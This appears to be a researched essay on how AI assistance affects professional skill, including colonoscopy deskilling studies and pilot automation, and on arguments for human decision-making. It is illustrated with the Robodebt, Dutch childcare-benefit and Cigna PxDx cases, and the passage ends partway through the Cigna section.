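In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues used records from four Polish centres that introduced such software in November and December 2021. As part of a trial, the centres then did colonoscopies with or without the AI depending on the date, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months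 before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, it fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

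Doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancer, so a real fall of this size would matter. However, the average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If they were missing more growths, these were probably mostly less advanced, although the numbers are too small to rule out a modest change in detection of advanced adenomas or cancers.

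Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on. This explanation partly answers an objection from Johan Hulleman of Manchester University, who told Michigan Public (2025) that three months seemed very short to lose a skill that had taken 26 years to build. A doctor might still recognise adenomas as well as before but search the edges of the picture less carefully. The habit of searching carefully could lapse quickly, and perhaps return quickly.

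### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent searching.

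The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. The researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for unrecorded differences, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

The results with AI make the fall in unaided detection harder to interpret. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That was more than they found without it in the same months, but less than they had found before the software arrived, although the second difference could be due to chance. The doctors' own searching may have deteriorated so much that the software only partly made up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case some of the fall had nothing to do with skill.

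Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They conclude that if using AI makes doctors' unaided work worse, many trials have exaggerated its benefit, because those trials measured it against unaided work by doctors who also use AI.

Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more.

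Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. The study's researchers have also become more cautious. Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In their December 2025 reply to letters about the study, they called it hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect was genuine.

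### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

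| Endoscopists | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI was removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Only the inexperienced group improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. For the experienced doctors, the difference between the first and last phases was compatible with anything from a drop of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The trial therefore makes a large lasting loss unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one. Its measure also depends on doctors' estimates of polyp size, which can vary considerably.

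The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that plans to abandon its software, but most hospitals are more likely to face the Polish situation, in which doctors normally have AI and occasionally have to work without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also detected no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

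*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI installed in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection rates without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept their high rates, while the weaker ones showed no clear change. But doctors may have improved through ordinary experience over the three years, which could hide some harm from AI.

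A published response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), cites another result from the same hospital, where doctors found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The response suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a doubtful measure of skill, because a colonoscopy that finds one tiny adenoma counts as much as one that finds a dangerous adenoma.

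### Which skills pilots lost

Aviation has a longer history of people taking over from automation. In their reply, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study as evidence that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. But not all flying skills fade equally. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

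The pilots' physical control held up fairly well, which differs somewhat from what Bainbridge expected. This result is not very reassuring for doctors or judges, whose work is largely the kind of thinking the pilots found hard. The US Federal Aviation Administration responded to concern about manual skills with a 2013 safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

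### Skills that trainees never acquire

An experienced endoscopist's performance can be compared with their own earlier record to see whether they have lost skill, but a trainee who learns with AI from the start has no such record. The trainee may reach an acceptable standard with the software without anyone noticing that they can't work alone, so it is more useful to compare them with similar trainees who learned without AI.

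The Norwegian trial had no such comparison group. Its inexperienced doctors were no worse after using AI, but they might have been expected to improve in the 17 months or so that passed, on average, between their first and last phases. Their overall detection rate rose, but the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may already have learned most of what they would. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results are weak evidence either way. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so none was a complete beginner.

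Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to trainees and early-career doctors first, because they benefit most while using it. This group may also have the most to lose. In one of the letters about the Polish study, gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for the software's marks will never develop an expert's way of searching. They want training programmes to include regular sessions with the AI switched off and structured tests of competence.

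Trainees can also lose practice when AI reduces the number of cases people handle, as it did in the Swedish breast screening trial. A junior radiologist then has fewer ordinary mammograms to learn from. Junior lawyers might have a similar problem at a firm where software writes all the first drafts, because they would spend more time correcting arguments and less time constructing them.

Skill loss would be harder to measure in law than in medicine. Laboratories can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma, and clinics already record how often each doctor finds one. No comparable figure exists for the quality of a lawyer's reasoning, so a firm would have to give its junior staff the same problem to solve without AI and have experienced lawyers mark the answers without knowing who had trained with AI.

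### What professionals fear

Doctors worry much more about their juniors losing skills than about losing their own. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US doctors in January and February, though only 1,163 answered the question on skill loss. Of those, 88% were at least mildly concerned about it. 70% were very or somewhat concerned about medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training), 40% about colleagues and 28% about themselves.

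Vanity may explain some of this gap, but the gap also fits the idea that people who learned before AI can fall back on what they learned. Among doctors with less than ten years in practice, 35% were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. The doctors surveyed most commonly used AI to summarise research and write notes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, so most were predicting a loss of diagnostic skill rather than describing one they had noticed.

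Health workers in Kenya expressed a similar fear after using AI. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AIFYA, a tablet system that recommends treatment for newborn babies and links each recommendation to the national guidelines. Of 33 nurses, clinical officers and other staff who answered a survey, 17 named over-dependence as their main concern and ten named inaccurate recommendations, though 30 of the 33 found the system useful.

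They had some reason to worry about both. Specialists judged 12 of 118 recommendations incorrect, and most of the disagreements involved doses for extremely premature babies. A nurse who has stopped working out doses unaided may not notice that one is wrong. But the links to the guidelines could teach staff the correct treatment. Kuria and colleagues found that staff followed the guidelines more closely over the ten months, although the study had no comparison group and did not test anyone without the tablet.

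Neither survey measured skill. Professionals may also not notice their own decline, because an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually gets no sign of the mistake. Members of the public who fear losing the ability to think for themselves have the same difficulty. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians and found only the Polish study.

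### Which skills can people safely give up?

Some loss of skill may be acceptable in exchange for a better tool. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, compare AI to calculators and autopilot and prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

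The Polish data do not clearly show that doctors shifted their attention to anything more useful. Doctors did not find a greater number of advanced adenomas than before, although the study did not measure how thoroughly they exposed the bowel. Such a shift is plausible, but a hospital would have to check that it was happening.

Whether AI assistance is worth a loss of unaided skill depends partly on how often the AI is available. Suppose a clinic's doctors find adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients before the clinic buys AI software. Afterwards, they find them in 33 of every 100 with the AI and 22 without it. The clinic gains five detections per 100 patients when the AI is on and loses six when it is off, so total detections rise if the AI is on for more than about 55% of patients. If the software almost never fails, even a large loss of unaided skill would reduce detections only slightly.

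This calculation assumes that people know when the AI isn't working. Software that stops working is easier to cope with than software that keeps running but misses an unfamiliar kind of growth. In the second case nobody switches to unaided work, and the doctor has to notice what the software has missed, which reviewers often fail to do even when they are in practice. The Polish detection rate did not count sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The researchers agree with their critics that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this in a trial.

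Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately and to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion of hands-on control in every shift. If the AI does help, patients examined while it is off get a less effective search. Simulation avoids this problem, though doctors may search more carefully when they know they are being tested.

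How much unaided skill an organisation needs also depends on whether the work can wait. Bainbridge distinguished processes that operators can shut down from those they have to keep under control, such as flying an aircraft. If the software fails, a clinic can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy, but emergency doctors still have to diagnose a patient with chest pain, so they need to be able to do it unaided.

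## Why might people be owed a human decision even from a less accurate human?

People have the strongest claim to a human decision, even a less accurate one, when the outcome depends on a moral choice or when the state is about to use force against them. Most other arguments for a human decision support only weaker protections, such as a person to appeal to or an official who is accountable for the system.

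Suppose a benefits office can choose between software that gets 80 of every 1,000 claims wrong and caseworkers who get 100 wrong. If claimants still have a right to a caseworker's decision, the reason can't be that caseworkers make fewer mistakes.

Huq points out that people choose a system's design, its training data and what it should predict, so every automated decision already contains some human judgement. He concludes that a right to a human decision must concern timing, meaning that a person has to consider the claimant's own case after the software has assessed it, or instead of the software.

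### Someone to hold responsible

One argument for a human decision is that somebody should have to answer for it:

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, somebody should be responsible.
2. People are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and could act differently.
3. Nobody has this control over the decisions of a system that learns.
4. A person should therefore make the decision.

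Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody may have enough control over a machine that learns to be held responsible for what it does. Usually the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from its passengers' movements and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. The delay isn't a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias calls the lack of anyone to hold responsible in such cases a responsibility gap.

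However, he doesn't conclude that a person should decide. One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy samples. He calls having an expert verify every diagnosis "the trivial solution", but the software is for places that have no expert. He thinks society can't do without such machines and must find another way to deal with the gap.

Organisations also have some control over the software most professionals use. They can stop a model from learning, test it, and find out roughly how often it errs before relying on it. Whoever sets the cut-off for a cancer screening system can know roughly how many cancers it will miss, though not which women's. Matthias denies that statistics like these settle who is responsible for a particular error. But a manager who halves the number of nurses on a night shift is responsible if a patient suffers as a result, even though the manager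 couldn't have predicted which patient it would be.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain how people can be responsible for decisions they didn't make individually. They start from a theory that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, is still responsible for the outcome. They say a system must meet two conditions to be under meaningful human control.

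They call one of these tracking. The system has to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if they changed. Their example of a failure is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs reliably, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Benefits software that relied on postcodes when the law bases eligibility on income could fail in the same way, even if most of its decisions were correct.

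The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and realises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

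A human in the loop doesn't guarantee either condition, since the person may only be pressing a button when a light comes on. A system can also meet both conditions without anyone deciding the individual case. The director of a screening programme could satisfy tracing by understanding what the software misses and accepting responsibility for the cut-off, even if no radiologist read the scans classified as normal. Tracking might be harder to satisfy if the software receives only the images and not the woman's history.

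Adding a person can even make the division of responsibility less fair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

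An organisation could avoid this by giving its reviewers enough time, information and authority. But the reviewers would then be responsible because they have real control, and people who control the whole system can be responsible for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is harder to assign as systems become more complex and people share more tasks with technology. A benefits office should therefore name the person who answers for its software before anything goes wrong, and give that person the power to change it or stop using it.

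### Being heard by someone who can change the outcome

People often know things about their own case that nobody else knows, and respecting them means letting them explain those things. Explaining is pointless unless whoever listens can understand what they say and change the decision. If only a person can do both, claimants need a human to decide their case.

Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

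Huq replies that an appeals system can't admit only people like her. He imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", who appeal even though the software was right to refuse their claims. Reviewers won't always be able to tell the two groups apart, so appeals, like other kinds of human review, could add more errors than they remove. The people who appeal may also be those with the most money or education. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes this point about exam grades. If most objections came from wealthy parents whose children had deserved their low marks, appeals could make the grades less accurate.

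The benefits office could reduce this unfairness by helping claimants to appeal and by checking a random sample of refusals itself. It might also accept wrongly granting some extra claims so that it wrongly refuses fewer. But Huq is right that this has a cost too, since the money could have gone to someone in need.

He also argues that hearing people is often useless because the law has already fixed which facts count. A driver can't escape a speeding fine by explaining that the road was empty, but can still object that the camera photographed a different car. Even a strict rule can be applied to mistaken facts, as happened to Taylor.

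Huq thinks it is usually better to respond to such mistakes by improving the data or the software, because correcting cases one at a time can leave the underlying fault in place. This would help future applicants, but it would not give Taylor somewhere to live now. An office can correct individual cases and improve the system, and successful appeals are one way to find out what needs fixing.

Some people think that being heard matters even if it changes nothing. Huq doubts this, partly because most defendants in American criminal trials speak through a lawyer, and the law protects their choice of lawyer. But a defendant who speaks through a lawyer still has a judge or jury to listen, and automation would remove that listener.

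His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that going before a human can be humiliating, especially if a hurried official dislikes a claimant or airs their failings. Although people tend to rate a hearing before a human judge as fairer, some benefits claimants might prefer filling in a form to being judged by an official. This suggests offering a human hearing to people who want one instead of imposing it on everyone.

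People who receive an unfavourable decision also want reasons they can dispute. Huq observes that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a system's designers had reasons for its design. Those reasons may explain why income affects a claim, but they don't explain why the office believes a particular claimant earns too much. To dispute that belief, she needs to know which income figure the office used.

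Software can also give an explanation like this. Language models can read a claimant's account and revise an answer, so it is no longer obvious that only a human can respond to what someone says. But a model may change its answer because of how a reason is worded, not because the reason is good. The argument therefore supports letting people appeal to a human, at least until software can reliably recognise a good reason that its designers didn't anticipate. It doesn't show that a human has to make the original decision.

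### Statistics about other people

A related complaint is that software judges people by what others like them have done. Huq takes this complaint seriously for one kind of decision. He describes a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. The owner is out, but believes the screen is blue now based on how often it is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been another colour.

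This matters when a court decides whether someone committed a crime. If courts convicted people because of statistics about their neighbourhood, staying out of trouble would not protect anyone from conviction, so the threat of punishment would deter nobody. It matters less for a forecast, such as whether a defendant will miss a hearing, because there is no past act to establish. The complaint is a reason to require the right kind of evidence whether a person or software decides, because software can use evidence about the individual and people can rely on stereotypes.

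### Choosing, mercy and rules that misfire

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding means working out an answer by a procedure, which a computer can do. Choosing depends on judgement about what matters, which he thought came from living a human life. He argued that people should not give some tasks to computers even if computers could do them.

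Weizenbaum's distinction supports the following argument for human discretion:

1. Any rule written in advance will sometimes give a result that defeats its purpose.
2. To recognise such a case, someone has to understand what the rule is for and choose what matters more.
3. Applying the rule more accurately doesn't solve the problem.
4. Someone must therefore have the authority to make an exception.

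Suppose the benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses an appointment without giving notice, and a claimant misses hers because she is in labour. The software stops her payments, as the rule requires. A caseworker who kept paying her would break the rule, and an audit might count that among the caseworkers' 100 errors. The software may therefore look more accurate partly because it doesn't make sensible exceptions.

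Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be put into numbers, which changes the nature of the decision. They doubt that algorithms are ready for the emotional and moral side of judging people, or ever will be. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three things to consider in judging whether a rule allows for exceptions: how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm it could do. An office could meet part of this demand by having software pass uncertain cases to a person. That wouldn't help the woman in labour, though, because there is no uncertainty about whether she missed her appointment.

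Discretion also allows prejudice, because a judge who is free to show mercy may show it mostly to defendants who seem familiar. Huq's main example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which judges had to follow until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Afterwards, sentences varied more from judge to judge, with the differences almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew.

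But rules can also be unjust, and applying them strictly spreads the injustice to everyone they cover. The same federal guidelines once treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most people sentenced for crack offences were Black. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could give shorter sentences because they disagreed with this ratio. This discretion let some judges correct a racial disparity that the rule had produced. Courts can limit, but not remove, the danger of prejudice by requiring written reasons for exceptions and publishing who receives them.

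Huq also argues that a hope of mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because nobody has a right to mercy. But people can have a right to be considered for something without a right to receive it. A job applicant has no right to the job, yet can complain if nobody looked at the application. Similarly, a defendant might reasonably demand a judge who is capable of mercy. A court could program software to shorten sentences under certain conditions, but that would be another rule, which could also misfire.

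Huq is closer to Weizenbaum than his criticism of the right to a human decision suggests. He accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, which he thinks include many of the questions that courts now settle. But he sees this as a limit of the technology that lasts only until machines can settle moral questions, whereas Weizenbaum would still object even then.

A person should decide criminal sentences and whether to continue a dying patient's treatment, because these decisions are mostly moral. When a benefits rule usually works, letting claimants ask a person for an exception may be enough.

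### People who can refuse

Governments and companies have traditionally needed many people to carry out their decisions, and some of those people may refuse an unjust order. Software carries out an unjust order unless someone has designed it not to. Replacing those people with software therefore removes one of the limits on the power of whoever controls it.

Suppose a minister wants the benefits office to cut off people who have joined a protest. Some of its 500 caseworkers might refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If the system were automated, the minister might need only a few engineers to cooperate. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (Langford, 2020) reports critics' warnings that automated public decisions could bring new forms of social control and arbitrariness.

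An unjust policy that needs 500 people is usually harder to carry out than one that needs five, particularly if the law protects those who refuse. But professionals are not a dependable safeguard. Many obey unjust orders, and some refuse just ones, as a county clerk in Kentucky did in 2015 when she stopped issuing marriage licences so that she wouldn't have to issue them to same-sex couples.

Huq accepts that with automation, each use of power takes fewer resources. He suggests there might be a duty to keep a person involved in lethal drone strikes if doing so prevented a rapid increase in strikes without seriously harming the war effort. But he doubts that an individual right could restrain a powerful state or company, because isolated people would struggle to use such a right together. He would prefer to break up concentrations of power directly.

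His criticism applies to a right that people have to claim for themselves, but the law could also make human approval compulsory. An arrest could require an officer's agreement whether or not the suspect asked for it. This requirement would have to be a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, because an appeal after 10,000 arrests comes too late. Even then, it would restrain nobody if officers approved every name without looking.

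### Mistakes that everyone shares

A widely used system can make the same mistake everywhere, while independent people tend to make different ones. Suppose 1,000 people who deserve a loan each apply to three banks. If loan officers wrongly refuse 10% of such applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three banks will refuse one person on average. If the banks use the same software, which wrongly refuses 8% and gives each applicant the same answer at every bank, all three will refuse 80.

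| | Loan officers | Shared software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals across the three banks | 300 | 240 |
| People wrongly refused by all three | 1 | 80 |

The software makes fewer mistakes, but it shuts 80 people out completely. Average accuracy doesn't show this because it counts wrong refusals regardless of how many the same person receives.

Real loan officers aren't independent, however. If all of them distrust applicants from the same neighbourhood, they will refuse many of the same people. And once somebody finds the fault in shared software, one correction can fix it at every bank, whereas thousands of loan officers may take years to change their habits.

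The banks could reduce the risk without employing any loan officers if they used systems that make different mistakes. Buying from different suppliers might not achieve this, because suppliers may have trained their systems on similar data. A regulator would have to test the systems on the same applicants and count how many people every system wrongly refuses.

### The people who pay for a human decision

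Anyone who knowingly chooses the less accurate decision-maker has to justify that choice to the people who are wrongly judged as a result. If the benefits office keeps its caseworkers, it knows in advance that it will make 20 more mistakes per 1,000 claims, and the claimants who suffer from those mistakes haven't agreed to this.

Keeping the less accurate caseworkers changes who gets a wrong decision, as well as adding 20 errors. Suppose the software would misjudge 80 claimants and the caseworkers 100, including 30 whom both would misjudge. By keeping the caseworkers, the office helps 50 people whom the software would have misjudged and harms 70 whom the software would have judged correctly. Those 70 could fairly ask what was worth more than a correct decision on their claims.

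Huq mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to relying on human judgement, which had a far lower success rate. Finding a bad pipe doesn't call for mercy or for hearing anyone's side of the story, so it's hard to see what residents gained that could make up for the defective pipes left in the ground.

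Societies sometimes accept less accurate decisions to protect something else. American courts may exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, even if a guilty person then goes free. But the courts can say what they are protecting. If people want a human only because they are used to one, their preference is what Huq calls aesthetic, and it can't justify extra wrongful refusals.

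It also matters who bears the risk. A patient who insists on a less accurate doctor mostly risks their own health, which adults are usually allowed to do, but a defendant who insists on a less accurate bail judge may put other people in danger.

Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. He would also require due process, privacy and equality, but presents the idea as tentative and leaves many details open. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his aim as improving machines instead of replacing them with people.

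A right to a well-calibrated system would protect far more people than an appeal that few of them use. But claimants couldn't check the system themselves, so the right would depend on auditors with access to it. It would also offer little to someone a good system misjudges. Huq answers that an error isn't in itself a wrong, since criminal courts knowingly accept that they will convict some innocent people. But those courts also let convicted people appeal, and people judged by a well-calibrated system could be given the same protection.

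### Which reasons require a human?

The table gives the least that would satisfy each argument.

| Reason | Human needed | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone should answer for harm | Not for individual cases | A named person who understands the system and can change or stop it |
| People should be heard and get reasons they can dispute | To appeal to | A reviewer who can change the outcome in time |
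| Rules sometimes defeat their own purpose | To appeal to | A reviewer who can make exceptions |
| Some decisions are moral choices or call for mercy | To decide | A person who weighs the case and gives reasons |
| Officials should be able to refuse an unjust order | To decide | Compulsory approval by someone whom the law protects |
| One system can repeat a mistake everywhere | No | Systems with different faults, and tests for shared errors |

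The right to appeal to a human is not enough if the person affected can't use it. An unconscious patient can't object to a decision about treatment, and a woman whose scan the software wrongly clears doesn't know she has anything to dispute. An appeal also can't give back a week someone has already spent in jail. In such cases the organisation has to catch the mistake before the decision takes effect. A person could do this, but when the mistake is purely factual, as with a missed cancer, a second system might do it better.

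## What happened when human review was missing or only nominal?

Governments in Australia and the Netherlands wrongly accused or billed many people after automated systems flagged them and officials failed to check the results properly. Lawsuits allege similar failures at two American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, but no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### Robodebt in Australia

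Robodebt was a simple automated rule with no machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments, some dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. As Information Age describes, the department compared these reports with tax office data and averaged each person's yearly income.

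Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a student earns nothing for half the year while on benefits, then earns A$26,000 by working the other half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported no income. An expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry says in The Conversation that the method was particularly unsuitable for students because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

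Before Robodebt, officers treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for pay records. The new scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The Royal Commission later concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But an officer who had to accept the averaged income figures would have sent out the same false debts, so the important loss was the check against what people had really earned.

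Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that Robodebt was under heavy criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. During that time a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal could cancel individual debts but couldn't stop the department from issuing more. The scheme ended only after a legal challenge that the government conceded, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in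 2020.

Officials knew about the legal problem from the start. LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services warned in early 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging. The commission found that proposal misleading. In its final report in July 2023, it called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

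### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a system that learned from data. From 2013, the system scored each claimant from 0 to 1 for how likely the claim was to be wrong or fraudulent, according to Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* documents that nationality was one of the risk factors.

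Amnesty International says the system became more discriminatory as it learned. This can happen when officials investigate more foreign claimants and so find more of their mistakes. A system that learns from those results will give similar people higher scores, even if Dutch claimants, who are investigated less, make just as many mistakes.

A civil servant was supposed to review each file with a high score. But the system gave the reviewer no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The reviewer couldn't tell whether a missing invoice or a foreign passport had raised the score. Reviewers had no particular error to look for, so the easiest course was to ask the family for more paperwork.

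This happened to Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband in 2014. They sent proof that they had spent the benefit on childcare, but the tax office kept asking for more documents without saying which ones. It then stopped their payments and demanded thousands of euros back for several different years.

JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) reports that more than 20,000 parents in the Netherlands were falsely accused of fraud. Many families fell into poverty, and Amnesty International also describes divorces and mental illness. The public learned about the risk model in 2019, and the Dutch government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

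Some of the harm began before the automated system that JUSTICE blames for the false accusations. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, who was told in 2012 to repay all the childcare benefit she had received since 2008. If the scoring began in 2013, it can't have selected her. The model affected whom officials investigated, but the tax authority was already treating families harshly, and for years the courts let it reclaim the whole benefit over a small mistake.

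### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each diagnosis. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares claims with the list and picks out those that don't match. In its formal reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The system is certainly much simpler than most of what people now call AI.

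Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna employs doctors, called medical directors, to do this. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors were signing refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed that they had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

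One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit."

Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without question because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Refusing claims in batches avoided that cost. In 2014 the company considered adding, and then added, a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It had estimated in a presentation that this would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and had acknowledged that patients would have a "negative customer experience".

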